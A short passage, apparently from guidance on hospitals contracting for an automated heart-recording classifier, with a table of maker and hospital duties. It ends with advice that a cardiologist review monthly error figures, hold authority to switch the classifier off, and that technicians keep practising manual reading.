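| Recorders | States which models and firmware versions it has tested | Reports any change |
| Errors | Investigates them and warns other hospitals | Sends confirmed misses and monthly counts |
| Stopping | Can withdraw a faulty version | Can switch the classifier off at once |

The contract doesn't replace the maker's legal duties after sale, and it can't transfer the hospital's duty to its patients. The hospital should therefore name one cardiologist to review the monthly figures, with the authority to stop using the classifier. That authority is only useful if technicians can take over the same day, so the hospital has to keep the old software working and give them regular practice at reading whole recordings without the classifier.
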